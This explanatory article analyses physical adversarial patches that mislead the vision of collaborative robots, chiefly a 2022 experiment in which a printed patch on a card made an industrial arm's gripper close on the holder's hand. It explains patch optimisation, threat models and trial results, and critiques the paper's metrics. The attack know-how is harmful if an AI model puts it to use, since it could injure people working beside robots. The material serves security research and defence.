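# Adversarial patches against the vision of collaborative robots and their networked control

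## Collaborative robots, their control networks and adversarial patches

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot, usually an arm, that works in the same space as people without a fence between them. Some cobots locate objects with a camera and a vision model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to find things such as a card, a machine part or a hand. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make such a model err while the pattern is in view. The model's output travels over a network to the cobot's motors, so an error can move the robot towards a person. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, demonstrated this on an industrial arm. In some trials, the gripper closed on the hand holding a card instead of on the card.

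### Four ways of working beside a robot

EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes a cobot as a robot that shares a workspace with an operator and carries out a task together with that person. Most installations involve less collaboration than this, and a large share of the cobots now in use lift parts or drive screws while somebody does a separate job nearby. In a 2024 European survey of working conditions, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots. Manufacturers give cobots less force, speed and reach than traditional industrial robots, but safety also depends on how the arm is used. An arm holding a knife is more dangerous than the same arm holding a block of foam, so the risk assessment has to cover the tool, the workpiece and the layout as well as the arm.

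Safety engineers distinguish four modes of collaborative operation, and a cell may combine them. In a *monitored stop*, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space, for example to fit a workpiece. The motors keep their power, and the control system checks that the arm stays still. The arm resumes its programme once the person has left.

In *hand guiding*, the operator and the arm move together, but the arm makes no movements of its own. The operator steers it with a device that has an emergency stop, and the arm stops if the operator lets go of the device.

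*Speed and separation monitoring* lets the person and the robot move independently as long as a protective distance remains between them. That distance depends on how fast each is moving, how quickly the controls and brakes respond and how accurately the sensors measure. If the person comes too close, the robot makes a protective stop. EU-OSHA lists safety-rated laser scanners, depth cameras and safety-rated radar as sensors for this.

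Under *power and force limiting*, the robot and the person may touch. Sensors on or in the arm detect the contact, and the arm stops or backs away to free the person before force and pressure exceed set limits. The 2025 edition of the robot-safety standard ISO 10218 includes these limits. Because the arm usually stops only after contact, EU-OSHA reserves this mode for specially designed robots with soft surfaces and no sharp edges, and asks that the arm's movements be predictable for the operator.

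A printed pattern threatens some of the four modes more than others. A monitored stop and separation monitoring both depend on sensing a person, so a patch could defeat them if the cell uses a camera and a learned model for that sensing. Hand guiding depends on the operator's hand on a device, and force limiting depends on forces in the arm, so neither needs images. Force limiting is still indirectly exposed, because an arm that follows a false camera reading no longer moves where the operator expects.

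### From the camera to the gripper

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2019), a reference chapter on the field, describes the general layout of a cyber-physical system as sensors that measure the physical process, controllers that compute a response, actuators that carry it out, and a network that joins them. In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system above the PLCs monitors them and can send them commands. PLCs and SCADA are both operational technology, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

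The cell that Jia and colleagues attacked shows the path in a small space. It consisted of a UR10e, a six-jointed arm from the manufacturer Universal Robots, with a gripper and a camera on top of the gripper. The camera sends video to a computer, the client, where a vision model locates the card and works out the coordinates of its centre. The client passes the coordinates to a second computer, the server. If they are changing, the server commands the arm to follow the card; if they stay put for two seconds, it commands the gripper to close. The arm's SCADA combines this command with readings from the arm's own sensors and issues the final commands to the joints and the gripper. (Jia and colleagues place the vision model on the client when they describe the design and on the server when they describe the experiments. The order of the steps is the same either way.)

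Their diagram of the cell has no separate PLC. In their general scheme, PLCs receive the sensor readings and drive the actuators under SCADA's supervision. The cell diagram instead shows the cobot's arm and SCADA as a single block, and the robot's built-in controller presumably does the PLC's work. A larger installation might add a PLC to coordinate the arm with a conveyor or a press.

An input image of 416 by 416 pixels in three colours holds about 519,000 numbers, but the client sends the server only two numbers. The server can test whether those two numbers are steady, but without the image it cannot test whether they belong to a card. The arm's controller treats an instruction to close the gripper at a reachable point as valid. A patch can therefore work without a break-in at the robot, because the false reading travels along the path as ordinary traffic.

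An intruder on the network can also change the image data after the camera has captured it. This is a digital perturbation, and it leaves the scene itself unchanged. Industrial networks have become easier for intruders to reach. Cardenas recounts that control equipment long communicated over serial lines, and that protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979, moved to internet-compatible networks only in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In the cobot cell, an ordinary Ethernet switch connected the client, the server and the arm. A patch requires less access than a digital perturbation, because an attacker only has to print it and get it in front of the camera.

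### Vision for the task and vision for safety

The camera on that gripper served the task by locating the card. A safety function, such as a protective stop, is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Vision that performs a safety function has to locate people, and the equipment should be safety-rated, which means that its makers built and assessed it to perform that function with a stated reliability. A webcam with a downloaded vision model has no such rating.

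When a patch misleads task vision, the arm goes to the wrong place, but its other protections still apply. The UR10e has 14 safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on joint position, speed, power and force. Jia and colleagues credited these functions with preventing severe harm, which allowed them to run the experiments with people's hands within reach, but judged them insufficient against deliberate attacks. Their trials partly support this judgment, since the gripper reached people's hands even though the arm had all these functions. The severity of a hand injury in another robot cell would depend on what the gripper holds and how strict the limits are.

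Misleading safety vision is worse, because safety vision is supposed to limit the harm from other errors. If the model misses a person, the robot does not slow down, and it may be moving at a speed that the designers allowed only for an empty space. The opposite error, detecting a person where nobody stands, stops the robot and interrupts production. A laser scanner is not vulnerable to this particular attack because it measures distance from reflected light and has no learned classifier for a printed pattern to mislead.

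Ordinary safety engineering alone does not cover the gap. IEC 61508, the general standard for control systems, starts from hazards, the likelihood of each failure and its consequences. Cardenas points out that such protections generally assume independent failures without malice, and that a wrong assumption gives an attacker the easiest way past them. A patch breaks the assumption of independence because it can produce the same error in frame after frame, and a second camera running the same model may well repeat the first camera's error.

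### Boxes and scores

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, an object detector returns boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. The card-picking cell used YOLOv3, a common detector that does this in a single pass. It divides the image into cells 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, for large, medium and small objects, giving 3,549 cells for a 416-pixel image. The network outputs candidate boxes for every cell. In the card detector, each box consisted of six numbers: its two position coordinates, its height and width, an object score for whether it contains anything, and a class score for whether that object is a card.

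Nearly all of these candidate boxes are empty or duplicates. A filter discards those whose scores fall below a threshold and then, where several boxes overlap heavily, keeps only the one with the highest score. Intersection over union measures this overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. The score threshold is adjustable, and it determines how far an attacker must lower an object's score to hide it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) gives 0.5 as the default for live video. At that setting, a patch can delete an object's box by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.4, without removing all trace of the object.

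Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that probably contain an object and then classify each one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put the number of regions at about 20,000 per image in *DPatch*. An attacker who wants to stop such a detector from detecting objects therefore has to attack far more targets than one who wants to change a classifier's single label.

### Computing a patch

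Engineers train a vision model by measuring its error on labelled images with a function called the loss. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each internal parameter would affect the error, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can use the same calculation but keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the image's pixels instead. The attacker then makes repeated small changes to the pixels to increase the error or bring the output closer to a chosen one.

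The first attacks of this sort spread faint changes over the entire picture. This works well in a computer file but mostly fails in front of a camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, attribute the failures to shifts in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, and Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, add that printing loses fine detail. An attacker also cannot alter every pixel of a real workshop.

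A patch gives up subtlety and confines the change to one small area, where it may be as strong as ink allows. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write the resulting image as

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * patch

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The mask m is the same size as the image and contains only zeros and ones. The original pixel remains where m is 0, and the patch's pixel replaces it where m is 1. (One line of the paper's running text has a minus sign between the two terms, but its numbered equation has a plus, as does the restatement in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018).) In a real scene, the sticker itself covers what lies behind it, and the formula simulates this during the computation.

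A patch that works in one position is nearly useless. When Karmon and colleagues computed one for a single image and a single location, shifting it by one pixel was enough to restore the correct label with high confidence. The remedy comes from Athalye and colleagues, under the name expectation over transformation. At each step the computation draws transformations at random, such as a new position, size, angle or brightness, and follows the gradient of the average result. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied this to patches by looking for the pattern p that maximises

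E[ log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A is the operation that transforms the patch p by t and places it on image x at location l. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Averaging over images matters as much as averaging over angles, since it makes the pattern independent of the background. Features that help only from one viewpoint contribute little to the average and fade, and what remains tends to work from many.

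Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on a 3D-printed turtle whose surface they had computed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A printed baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59. They also found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. The simulated range always approximates the real printer, lamps and lens, so success in simulation does not guarantee success with the physical object.

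Printing also limits the patch, because a digital pixel can take values brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer can reproduce. In Karmon and colleagues' tests on digital images, patches with unrestricted values made the target the most likely class in 89% of attempts, compared with 74.1% for patches within the valid range.

### From classifiers to detectors

The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits Brown and colleagues with the first demonstration of a trained patch. In their best-known example, a standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker next to the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

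It is not fully settled why the patch works. Brown and colleagues proposed that a classifier has to pick the most salient item in an image, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. If the explanation were right, the changes should have been concentrated in the patch. Often just as many were outside it, and in some images hardly any were inside it.

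Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to have a limited effect on a detector, which would report a toaster but still report everything else. Liu and colleagues tried the patch on Faster R-CNN and found that the detector still recognised the other objects. Their own patch, DPatch, attacked the boxes and the class scores together. Detectors are usually evaluated by mean average precision, which combines over all classes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. A DPatch of only 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of the image cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 75.10% to 0.98%.

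These were digital images, however, and Lee and Kolter found that the computation had never kept the pixels within the valid range. Once they enforced the range and varied the patch's position and angle, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's precision only from 40.9% to 26.8% at the 0.5 threshold. Their own patch, which maximised the detector's error directly, lowered it to 7.2%. Of all the object classes, "person" held up best against their patch at that setting, with a precision of 23.06%, which is relevant where the detector's job is to find people. (In their conclusion they report a fall from 55.4% to single digits, but the two figures belong to different thresholds.)

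Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it before a webcam. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had nearly always used something that overlapped the object to be hidden, but this patch suppressed objects elsewhere in the picture, including moving ones. It was weaker on distant objects and failed on those that the detector had found with enough confidence. Lee and Kolter show example frames but give no success rate. Even so, a sheet of paper on the workbench of a cobot cell might affect the detection of a person it doesn't overlap in the picture.

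### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Figures like these mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. NIST (2025) also uses the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities to classify attacks on machine learning. In its classification, a patch would be an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model without changing the model. A threat model for a cobot might describe a visitor who can hand the robot a marked card but cannot open the control cabinet or change a program.

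In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients on it directly. For example, a contractor might copy the detector's file from the cell's vision computer and design a patch against that copy. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters. A visitor might, for instance, compute a patch on a public detector, hoping that the cell's detector makes the same mistake.

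There is some evidence that a patch computed on one model can work against another. Liu and colleagues computed a patch on YOLO and applied it to Faster R-CNN, whose precision fell to 1.72%, though they used digital images. The evidence for printed patches is weaker. Brown and colleagues tested their printed sticker on a third-party phone app it was not designed for, and it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A black-box attacker can also send inputs to the model and learn from its outputs, which NIST calls query access. *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites one method that builds patches this way using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Someone who can hold objects in front of a cobot's camera and watch how the arm responds has a slower form of query access.

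An untargeted attack aims to cause any error. Against the card-picking arm, it succeeds whenever the gripper misses the card. A targeted attack aims to cause a particular error, such as making the gripper close where the hand is, so it must produce a specific false position. When a camera watches for people, an untargeted attack can also be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues count such an attack as successful when a detector takes a person for anything other than a person. If a robot slows down only when the detector reports somebody nearby, that error is enough to keep it from slowing down.

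## The card-picking robot of 2022: the attacker's access and the patch

The card-picking cell began as a demonstration in which a visitor holds out a card and a robot arm takes it. An industrial company built the card detector as a case study, and it appeared at a 2019 conference, Industrial Transformation Asia Pacific, as an example of where AI in industry was heading. Jia and colleagues, one of whom worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD, kept this set-up and computed a patch to stick on the card, aiming to make the arm grab the visitor's hand.

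### One working cycle

The cell has two Intel RealSense cameras. When the base camera, which stands near the arm, detects a waving hand, the server receives a start message and switches on the card detector and the tool camera. The tool camera sits on top of the gripper at a fixed distance and angle, so its view changes whenever the arm moves. The arm then follows the card until the detected centre has stayed still for two seconds, and the gripper closes. The arm carries the card to a set place for scanning, a step that Jia and colleagues mention in a second copy of their article but did not attack.

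The gripping step does not check for hands. The detector has only one class, "card", so it has no label for a hand. The base camera detects hands, but only to start the cycle. The tool camera can measure depth, but the experiment used only two-dimensional image coordinates.

Jia and colleagues assume in their threat model that the detector runs on the client, but they write in their account of the trials that it ran on the server. If it did run on the server, that machine held both the detector and the rules for moving the arm, and an attacker needed to get into only the server.

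### The four conditions

The threat model has four parts:

1. The attacker can read the detector's structure and parameters from the client.
2. The attacker can read from the server how it processes data and generates commands.
3. The attacker can alter the object to be detected, which here is the card.
4. The attacker cannot change any program in the system.

The first condition makes this a white-box attack. The second reveals two rules a patch must satisfy. The system ignores detections below a confidence threshold, and the gripper closes only on a steady position, so fooling the detector for a single frame would achieve nothing. The third condition gives the attacker a way into the scene. The fourth rests on the assumption that integrity checks, which detect changes to program code, would catch any tampering.

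This attacker cannot access the arm or its SCADA. Jia and colleagues argue that these parts are well protected and the robot-safety standard ISO 10218 restricts what operators may change in them. The client and the server are usually separate from the robot and are easier to reach over a network.

### Would an insider bother with a patch?

An attacker who already has access to the client and the server has simpler ways to do harm. If they can send messages as well as read files, they can send the server false coordinates without having to fool the camera. The robot may also be vulnerable. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, researchers at the security firm IOActive showed that a remote attacker could change a cobot's safety settings, possibly injuring people nearby. This is worse than a misplaced grip, because the safety settings prevent a misplaced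 grip from doing serious damage.

The patch makes more sense for an attacker who can read files but not write to them. It changes no files, so a code-integrity check wouldn't detect it. Read access is also easier to get, and the attacker needs it only once, since a copy of the detector's file stays useful until somebody retrains the detector. Jia and colleagues cite a public code repository from 2020 for the business-card demonstration. If it held the trained detector as well as the code, anybody could have met the first condition without breaking in.

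The third condition is demanding because the patch is on the card, and the hand at risk belongs to whoever is holding the card. A visitor who brings a marked card endangers only their own fingers. To hurt somebody else, the attacker has to get the card into that person's hand, for example by tampering with a stack of cards that others will use. In a factory, the equivalent would be a pattern on a part or its packaging that a worker later holds out to the robot. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a malicious object arrives in a shipment and causes a warehouse robot to grasp wrongly or collide with something.

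The victim might also notice the patch, since Jia and colleagues made no attempt to camouflage it and concede that it looks unusual and is easy to spot. They nevertheless conclude that the attack "could potentially be performed in the wild". This seems fair for an attacker who has the detector's file and some control over what other people hand to the robot, but far fewer people meet those conditions than could walk up to the cell with a card.

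### An outsider with only the card

The main obstacle for a visitor without inside access is the lack of the detector's parameters. The visitor also does not know the confidence threshold or the two-second rule, and has no pictures from the tool camera. The pictures matter less, because Jia and colleagues estimate that ten seconds of video would supply enough training images, and a visitor could film the cell, though not from the gripper's position.

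The outsider could try a published patch or compute one on a public detector. Liu and colleagues' digital patch carried over to a second detector, but Quaranta (2025), in a thesis on evading drone detectors, found that existing patches from the literature had limited effect on newer models.

Printing weakens a patch further. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a test of a DPatch that was computed digitally with the default settings of a public software library and then applied physically. YOLOv3's average confidence in five objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.88. Most of the drop came from a cup, which went from 0.97 to 0.58. Confidence in the car fell by 0.03, and confidence in a potted plant rose slightly. The experimenters knew which detector they were attacking and used the same camera throughout, so an outsider who doesn't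 know the detector should expect to do no better with an off-the-shelf patch.

The other black-box route is trial and error. *Patch of Invisibility* (2025) describes a method that needs no gradients and relies solely on the detector's outputs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that an earlier version used up to 110,000 queries to lower a detector's average precision by about 43 percentage points, to 23.2%, without a physical test. These methods use the detector's scores, but somebody holding a card in front of the arm can see only whether it follows, hesitates or grips. They would also have to print every candidate. At one candidate every ten seconds, testing 110,000 would take nearly 13 days of nonstop work at the robot.

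Jia and colleagues did not test an attacker who lacked the detector's parameters, so any estimate of that attacker's chances is a guess. Such an attacker might be able to spoil the grip, but seems much less likely to direct it to the hand, given how often that failed even with full knowledge of the detector.

### Why a position is harder to move than a label

*ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes an early physical attack on Faster R-CNN, reports that an attacker who wants to change a label must mislead the detector's classification in many boxes at different scales. But each box has a class score that responds smoothly to changes in the pixels, so the attacker can shift the score by adjusting the pixels gradually.

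The final position is harder to optimise, because the detector produces it by discarding the boxes that fall below the thresholds and choosing among the rest. A small change to the patch usually leaves that choice the same, until the detector chooses another box and the reported centre jumps. Between jumps, the gradient gives little information about how to bring the next one closer. The attacker also cannot gradually move the card's box to the hand, because YOLOv3 keeps the centre of every box inside the grid cell that produced it. The detector must choose a box from a different part of the picture for the reported centre to land on the hand.

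Earlier targeted attacks avoided this difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' version, the detector reports the patch itself and ignores everything else, so the false detection appears wherever the patch is. Jia and colleagues needed a false detection on the hand while the patch was on the card. The label also had to remain "card", since the server would not act on anything else. They state the two goals formally. With f for the detector, x for the image, p for the patch and loc(p) for the patch's position, an untargeted attack requires

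f(x + p) ≠ f(x) for all loc(p)

and a targeted attack requires

f(x + p) = y_t for all loc(p)

where y_t is the output that the attacker wants, here a card at the position of the hand. The plus sign is shorthand for pasting the patch into the picture. The first line asks only for some difference in the output, while the second prescribes the output exactly. Both ask for the effect at every patch position, and the experiments fell short of this. Jia and colleagues found that the position "always" influenced the result, even when the loss was low. They suspect the step that compares overlapping boxes, and mention that the detector may sometimes take the patch for a small card.

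*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) had already defined a localisation attack as one that makes the detector draw a box of the wrong shape or position on the target object, and had studied sideways shifts. In one example, the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes around a person fell from about 95% to 44%. The misplaced box still touched the person, whereas the card attack needed a box on a different object. Jia and colleagues make a narrower claim, to be the first to report an attack on object locations that led to an incident with a human user of an actual system.

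### Suppressing the card and raising the hand

The loss that Jia and colleagues minimised has one term for the card and one for the hand. The card term adds up the scores that lead the detector to report a card, so reducing it makes the detector less likely to report one. Earlier attacks had often used only the highest score, but once the best box dropped out, a neighbouring one could take its place. Jia and colleagues included every score above the threshold, at all three of the detector's scales.

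The hand term covers whatever the detector registers as an object but not as a card. It shrinks as the scores there rise, so minimising it pushes the detector towards reporting a card at the hand. An untargeted attack can succeed just by making the real card vanish from the detector's output, but a targeted attack must also make the detector report a card at the hand, to give the gripper a new place to close.

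The computation uses thresholds to separate the card's scores from the hand's. It subtracts a threshold from each score and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A score below the threshold therefore becomes zero, and a score above it becomes the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. The card term requires both the object score and the card score to exceed their thresholds, while the hand term requires the object score to be above its threshold and the card score to be below. This imitates the detector's own filter, but produces a graded quantity instead of a yes or no, so the computation can follow its gradient.

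The thresholds also limit the attack. If the detector does not register the hand as an object at all, the ReLU returns zero and the hand term has no effect. This happened in some of Jia and colleagues' images, where they could not increase the hand's object score. They suggest that the lighting or the background colour was too similar to the hand. Another reason may be that the detector was trained to find cards, which gave it little basis for detecting a hand as an object.

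The two aims also conflicted. When the loss included the object and class scores for both card and hand, the attack was strongest in that the detector no longer found the card, but the false detection did not always fall on the hand. A narrower loss, with the card's object score and the hand's class score, reached the hand "most of the time". That remark comes from the discussion of patches trained on a single image, and it does not fit well with the 23.33% success rate on the test set. Jia and colleagues do not state which loss produced the patch for that test.

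To prepare the patch for physical use, the computation also placed it at random positions, varied its size and corrected for differences between the digital pattern and a scan of the print. A patch taken straight from a software library may not cover these kinds of variation.

### Thirty test images

Jia and colleagues computed the patch on 50 photographs and tested it on another 30. The photographs showed different cards in different people's hands, from various angles and distances. Both sets were taken under the same conditions, so the test gives little evidence of how the patch would work with other lighting or another background. The researchers chose matching conditions deliberately, because an attacker cares about one particular cell and needs fewer training images if they resemble it.

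The paper reports a success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and a fooling rate, the share in which the detector predicts a wrong location. The untargeted patch scored 100% on both. The targeted patch had a fooling rate of 100% and a success rate of 23.33% (7 of 30 images). With so few images, the 23.33% is a rough figure, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 41%.

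The two scores of 100% mean less than they appear to, because Jia and colleagues counted any shift in the card's detected centre after they added the patch as an effect. This follows from the formal definition, which requires only a different output. The smallest shift was 0.5 pixels in a picture of 2,000 by 1,500, or about a tenth of a pixel once the picture is shrunk to the detector's 416-pixel input, and a gripper would still find the card.

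Covering part of a card with plain coloured paper might well shift the centre of the detected box by half a pixel. Jia and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary sticker of the same size, so it is also unclear how much of the fooling rate is due to the computed pattern and how much to covering part of the card.

The averages are far larger. The untargeted patch moved the centre by 445.21 pixels on average, more than a fifth of the picture's width. The targeted patch moved it by 415.02 pixels on average, counting only the 23 images in which the attack missed the hand. The patch clearly disturbed the detector, but the averages combine images in which it misplaced the centre with images in which it found nothing. In the second case the detector returns the position (0,0), the corner of the picture, and Jia and colleagues note that values above 1,000 pixels usually have this cause.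 A card in the middle of the picture is 1,250 pixels from that corner. Eleven such cases out of 30 would be enough to produce an average of about 445 pixels even if the centre had hardly moved in the other 19. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the average alone cannot rule this out.

The difference matters for a robot because a detector that loses the card gives the arm nothing real to grip, while a predicted centre that moves a few hundred pixels to one side may send the gripper there. Jia and colleagues also describe the targeted patch's 100% fooling rate as the rate at which the detector predicted the targeted hand as a card. This cannot be right if only 7 of the 30 attacks reached the hand. Their definition of the fooling rate, which counts any wrong location, is consistent with both figures.

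Other researchers have looked for stricter measures. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct box, although a box that disappears still counts as a success. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) separates attacks that hide, create or alter an object, and adds a box-based measure to capture the practical impact. For the card picker, a useful measure would be how often the false centre missed the card by more than the gripper's opening. Jia and colleagues came closer to this in their trials on the physical arm, where they judged success by whether the gripper hit a hand.

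### Work since 2022

No one seems to have published a repeat of the card attack on a cobot with a newer detector, so the closest evidence comes from other settings. Quaranta found that published patches transferred poorly, then developed a white-box attack on newer YOLO detectors, including versions 5 and 8. Replacing YOLOv3 in the card cell would therefore probably make the 2022 patch useless, but would offer less protection against an attacker who could read the new detector's parameters too.

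Research on robot arms has largely moved on to policies, which are neural networks that turn a camera image into a movement without first outputting a box or coordinates. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites the card experiment but attacks vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single printed patch that disrupts several robot policies.

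Lee, Yoon and colleagues, who also cite the card experiment, studied attacks on a camera that moves with the gripper, as it does in the card picker and many later robots. Their policy steered a gripper towards a soup can, and they compared a flat patch with a patterned three-dimensional object. In simulation, the flat patch drew the gripper to itself in 73% of episodes when the camera saw it within 10 degrees of straight on, but in only 10.6% at angles between 70 and 90 degrees, because the pattern looks small and distorted from the side. The rate for the three-dimensional object fell from 78% to 34.2% over the same range. This matters for the card picker because people do not hold out a card at a fixed angle. Jia and colleagues included various angles in their photographs but did not break down their results by angle.

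On the card picker, causing any error was far easier than causing a chosen one, but Lee and colleagues found the reverse with a moving camera. Their robot failed to reach the can in 81.76% of episodes when they optimised the pattern to attract the gripper, compared with 15.2% when they optimised it merely to disrupt the robot. An arm that only swerves soon loses sight of the patterned object, and the policy then recovers, whereas moving towards the object keeps it in view. The card picker probably did not face this problem to the same degree, because its patch was on what the arm was following.

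They then tested printed objects on a real Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist, in 30 trials for each of two shapes in two settings. The gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object in 50% to 73.33% of trials. These rates are well above the 23.33% for the card images, but they aren't directly comparable because the robot had to approach a patterned object rather than a plain hand beside one. The experiment involved no contact with people.

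*Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that, even without an attack, networks built to grasp unfamiliar objects tend to treat a human hand, and things next to it, as something to pick up. Its remedy uses an adversarial patch to keep the robot from choosing the hand. The card picker was less prone to this error because its detector looked only for cards, and Jia and colleagues had to compute a pattern to cause it. A cobot with a general grasping network may make the same mistake when somebody holds out an object.

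## The card-picking robot of 2022: how false detections moved the gripper

In the image tests, an attack ended with a wrong position. On the physical arm, that position also had to pass through the program that decides when the arm moves and when the gripper closes. Jia and colleagues describe this program as a state machine, which means it is always in one of a few states, such as following the card or gripping it, and each new detection either keeps it in that state or moves it to another.

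### From a detected centre to a closed gripper

For each picture, the program discards the detected centre if the confidence is below the threshold. Otherwise, it compares the centre with earlier centres to decide whether the arm should follow the card or grip it. An unmarked card passes easily, with a confidence of 99.23% in one screenshot. Once the coordinates have stayed the same for two seconds, the program closes the gripper and switches the detector off.

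(In one passage, Jia and colleagues have the client apply the two-second rule and send nothing to the server until the coordinates have settled. The arm could not follow a moving card that way, so the server probably applies the rule, as they write elsewhere.)

An error that lasts for one frame has a different effect from one that persists:

| Step | One wrong frame | The same wrong position for two seconds |
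|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Stops it only if the score is low | Stops it only if the scores are low |
| Comparison of coordinates | Registers movement, so the arm starts to follow | Registers a card held still |
| Two-second rule | Starts the count again | Commands the gripper to close |
| Switching the detector off | Does not happen yet | Rules out a correction from later images |

The rule prevents the gripper from closing on a momentary mistake. It does not protect against a patch that only keeps the gripper from closing, because one wrong frame every two seconds may be enough to restart the count each time. How easily this happens depends on how far the coordinates may drift and still count as "the same", which Jia and colleagues do not specify.

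Nothing after the server checks the card's position again. The arm's sensors measure where the arm is, so their readings agree with the server's command even when the card is somewhere else. The attacker doesn't have to forge messages, as an intruder sending false data directly to the SCADA would, because the cell itself produces correctly formed messages with false content.

### Forty trials on the arm

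Tests on a complete system are uncommon in this field. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on self-driving car security, found that 74.6% of the works it covered had tested only the AI component. It warns that a vehicle's control loop can absorb a component's errors, so an attack that often succeeds on images may not affect the driving. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, give more weight to the opposite danger, that later stages amplify perception errors. Whether an error is absorbed or amplified depends on the system.

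Jia and colleagues ran 40 trials on the UR10e with printed patches, 20 untargeted and 20 targeted. They filmed the trials and checked the detector's output frame by frame. The untargeted attack succeeded in 18 of its 20 trials. The gripper missed the card in all 20 targeted trials and struck the hand in 5 of them.

The paper gives no margins of error. A standard exact calculation puts the 95% interval at about 68 to 99% for 18 of 20 and about 9 to 49% for 5 of 20. Both intervals assume the trials were independent, which would not quite hold if the same few people held the same few cards. Jia and colleagues do not report how many people and cards the trials involved. They also do not report how often the gripper missed an unmarked card, or one with a plain sticker, so the computed pattern may not have caused some of the misses.

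Jia and colleagues do not make clear what counted as success in the untargeted trials, but it was probably the gripper failing to take the card. They write that an attack succeeds once the robot hits a hand while gripping. By that definition, a patch with no particular aim hit the hand 18 times and a patch designed to hit it only five times. They also report that the attacks fooled the robot in 38 of all 40 trials (95%). That total includes all 20 targeted trials, so the robot was fooled in 18 untargeted trials, the same as the number of successes reported for them. If success there did mean failing to take the card, the robot hit a hand in only five trials, and the paper's overall success rate of 57.5% combines those five with 18 trials in which the gripper failed to take the card.

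The robot, which is designed to work next to people, struck the hand in 5 of 20 trials, and Jia and colleagues are right that 25% is a high rate where safety is at stake. The rate is also surprisingly close to the result on photographs, where the targeted patch reached the hand in 7 of 30. The patch had to mislead the detector only once on a photograph, but the arm moved only if the false position held for two seconds, which should have made successful attacks much rarer.

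### What two seconds of agreement should filter out

The paper does not give the detector's frame rate. At an assumed ten frames a second, two seconds of stability require 20 frames that agree. Suppose that the patch produces the same false position in any one frame with probability p, and that each frame is independent of the others. The chance that a given run of 20 frames all agree on that position is then

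p^20

This probability is only 12% for p = 0.90, but 67% for p = 0.98 and 82% for p = 0.99. At p = 0.25, close to the rate on photographs, it is about one in a trillion.

A person who keeps holding out the card gives the patch more than one chance to produce 20 false frames in a row. Under the same assumptions, the average wait for the first such run is (1/p^20 - 1)/(1 - p) frames. At p = 0.90 this is 72 frames, or about seven seconds, and a person might well hold the card out that long. At p = 0.50 it is about 58 hours. If frames really were independent, the two-second rule would stop nearly every mediocre patch but would only delay a very good one.

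Researchers studying self-driving cars reached a similar conclusion about tracking, which links detections from successive frames into the path of one object. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues, a different group from the one that attacked the card picker, examined a typical tracker running at 30 frames a second. It accepted a new object only after six consecutive detections and kept a known object for 60 frames after the last one. To erase an object, an attack therefore had to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. The researchers concluded that this required a success rate of at least 98% per frame, which no attack had reached by 2019.

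In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patches from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases. They then fed the measured rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, with ten runs for each setting. The attacks worked best at long range, and the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached the point where it had to brake.

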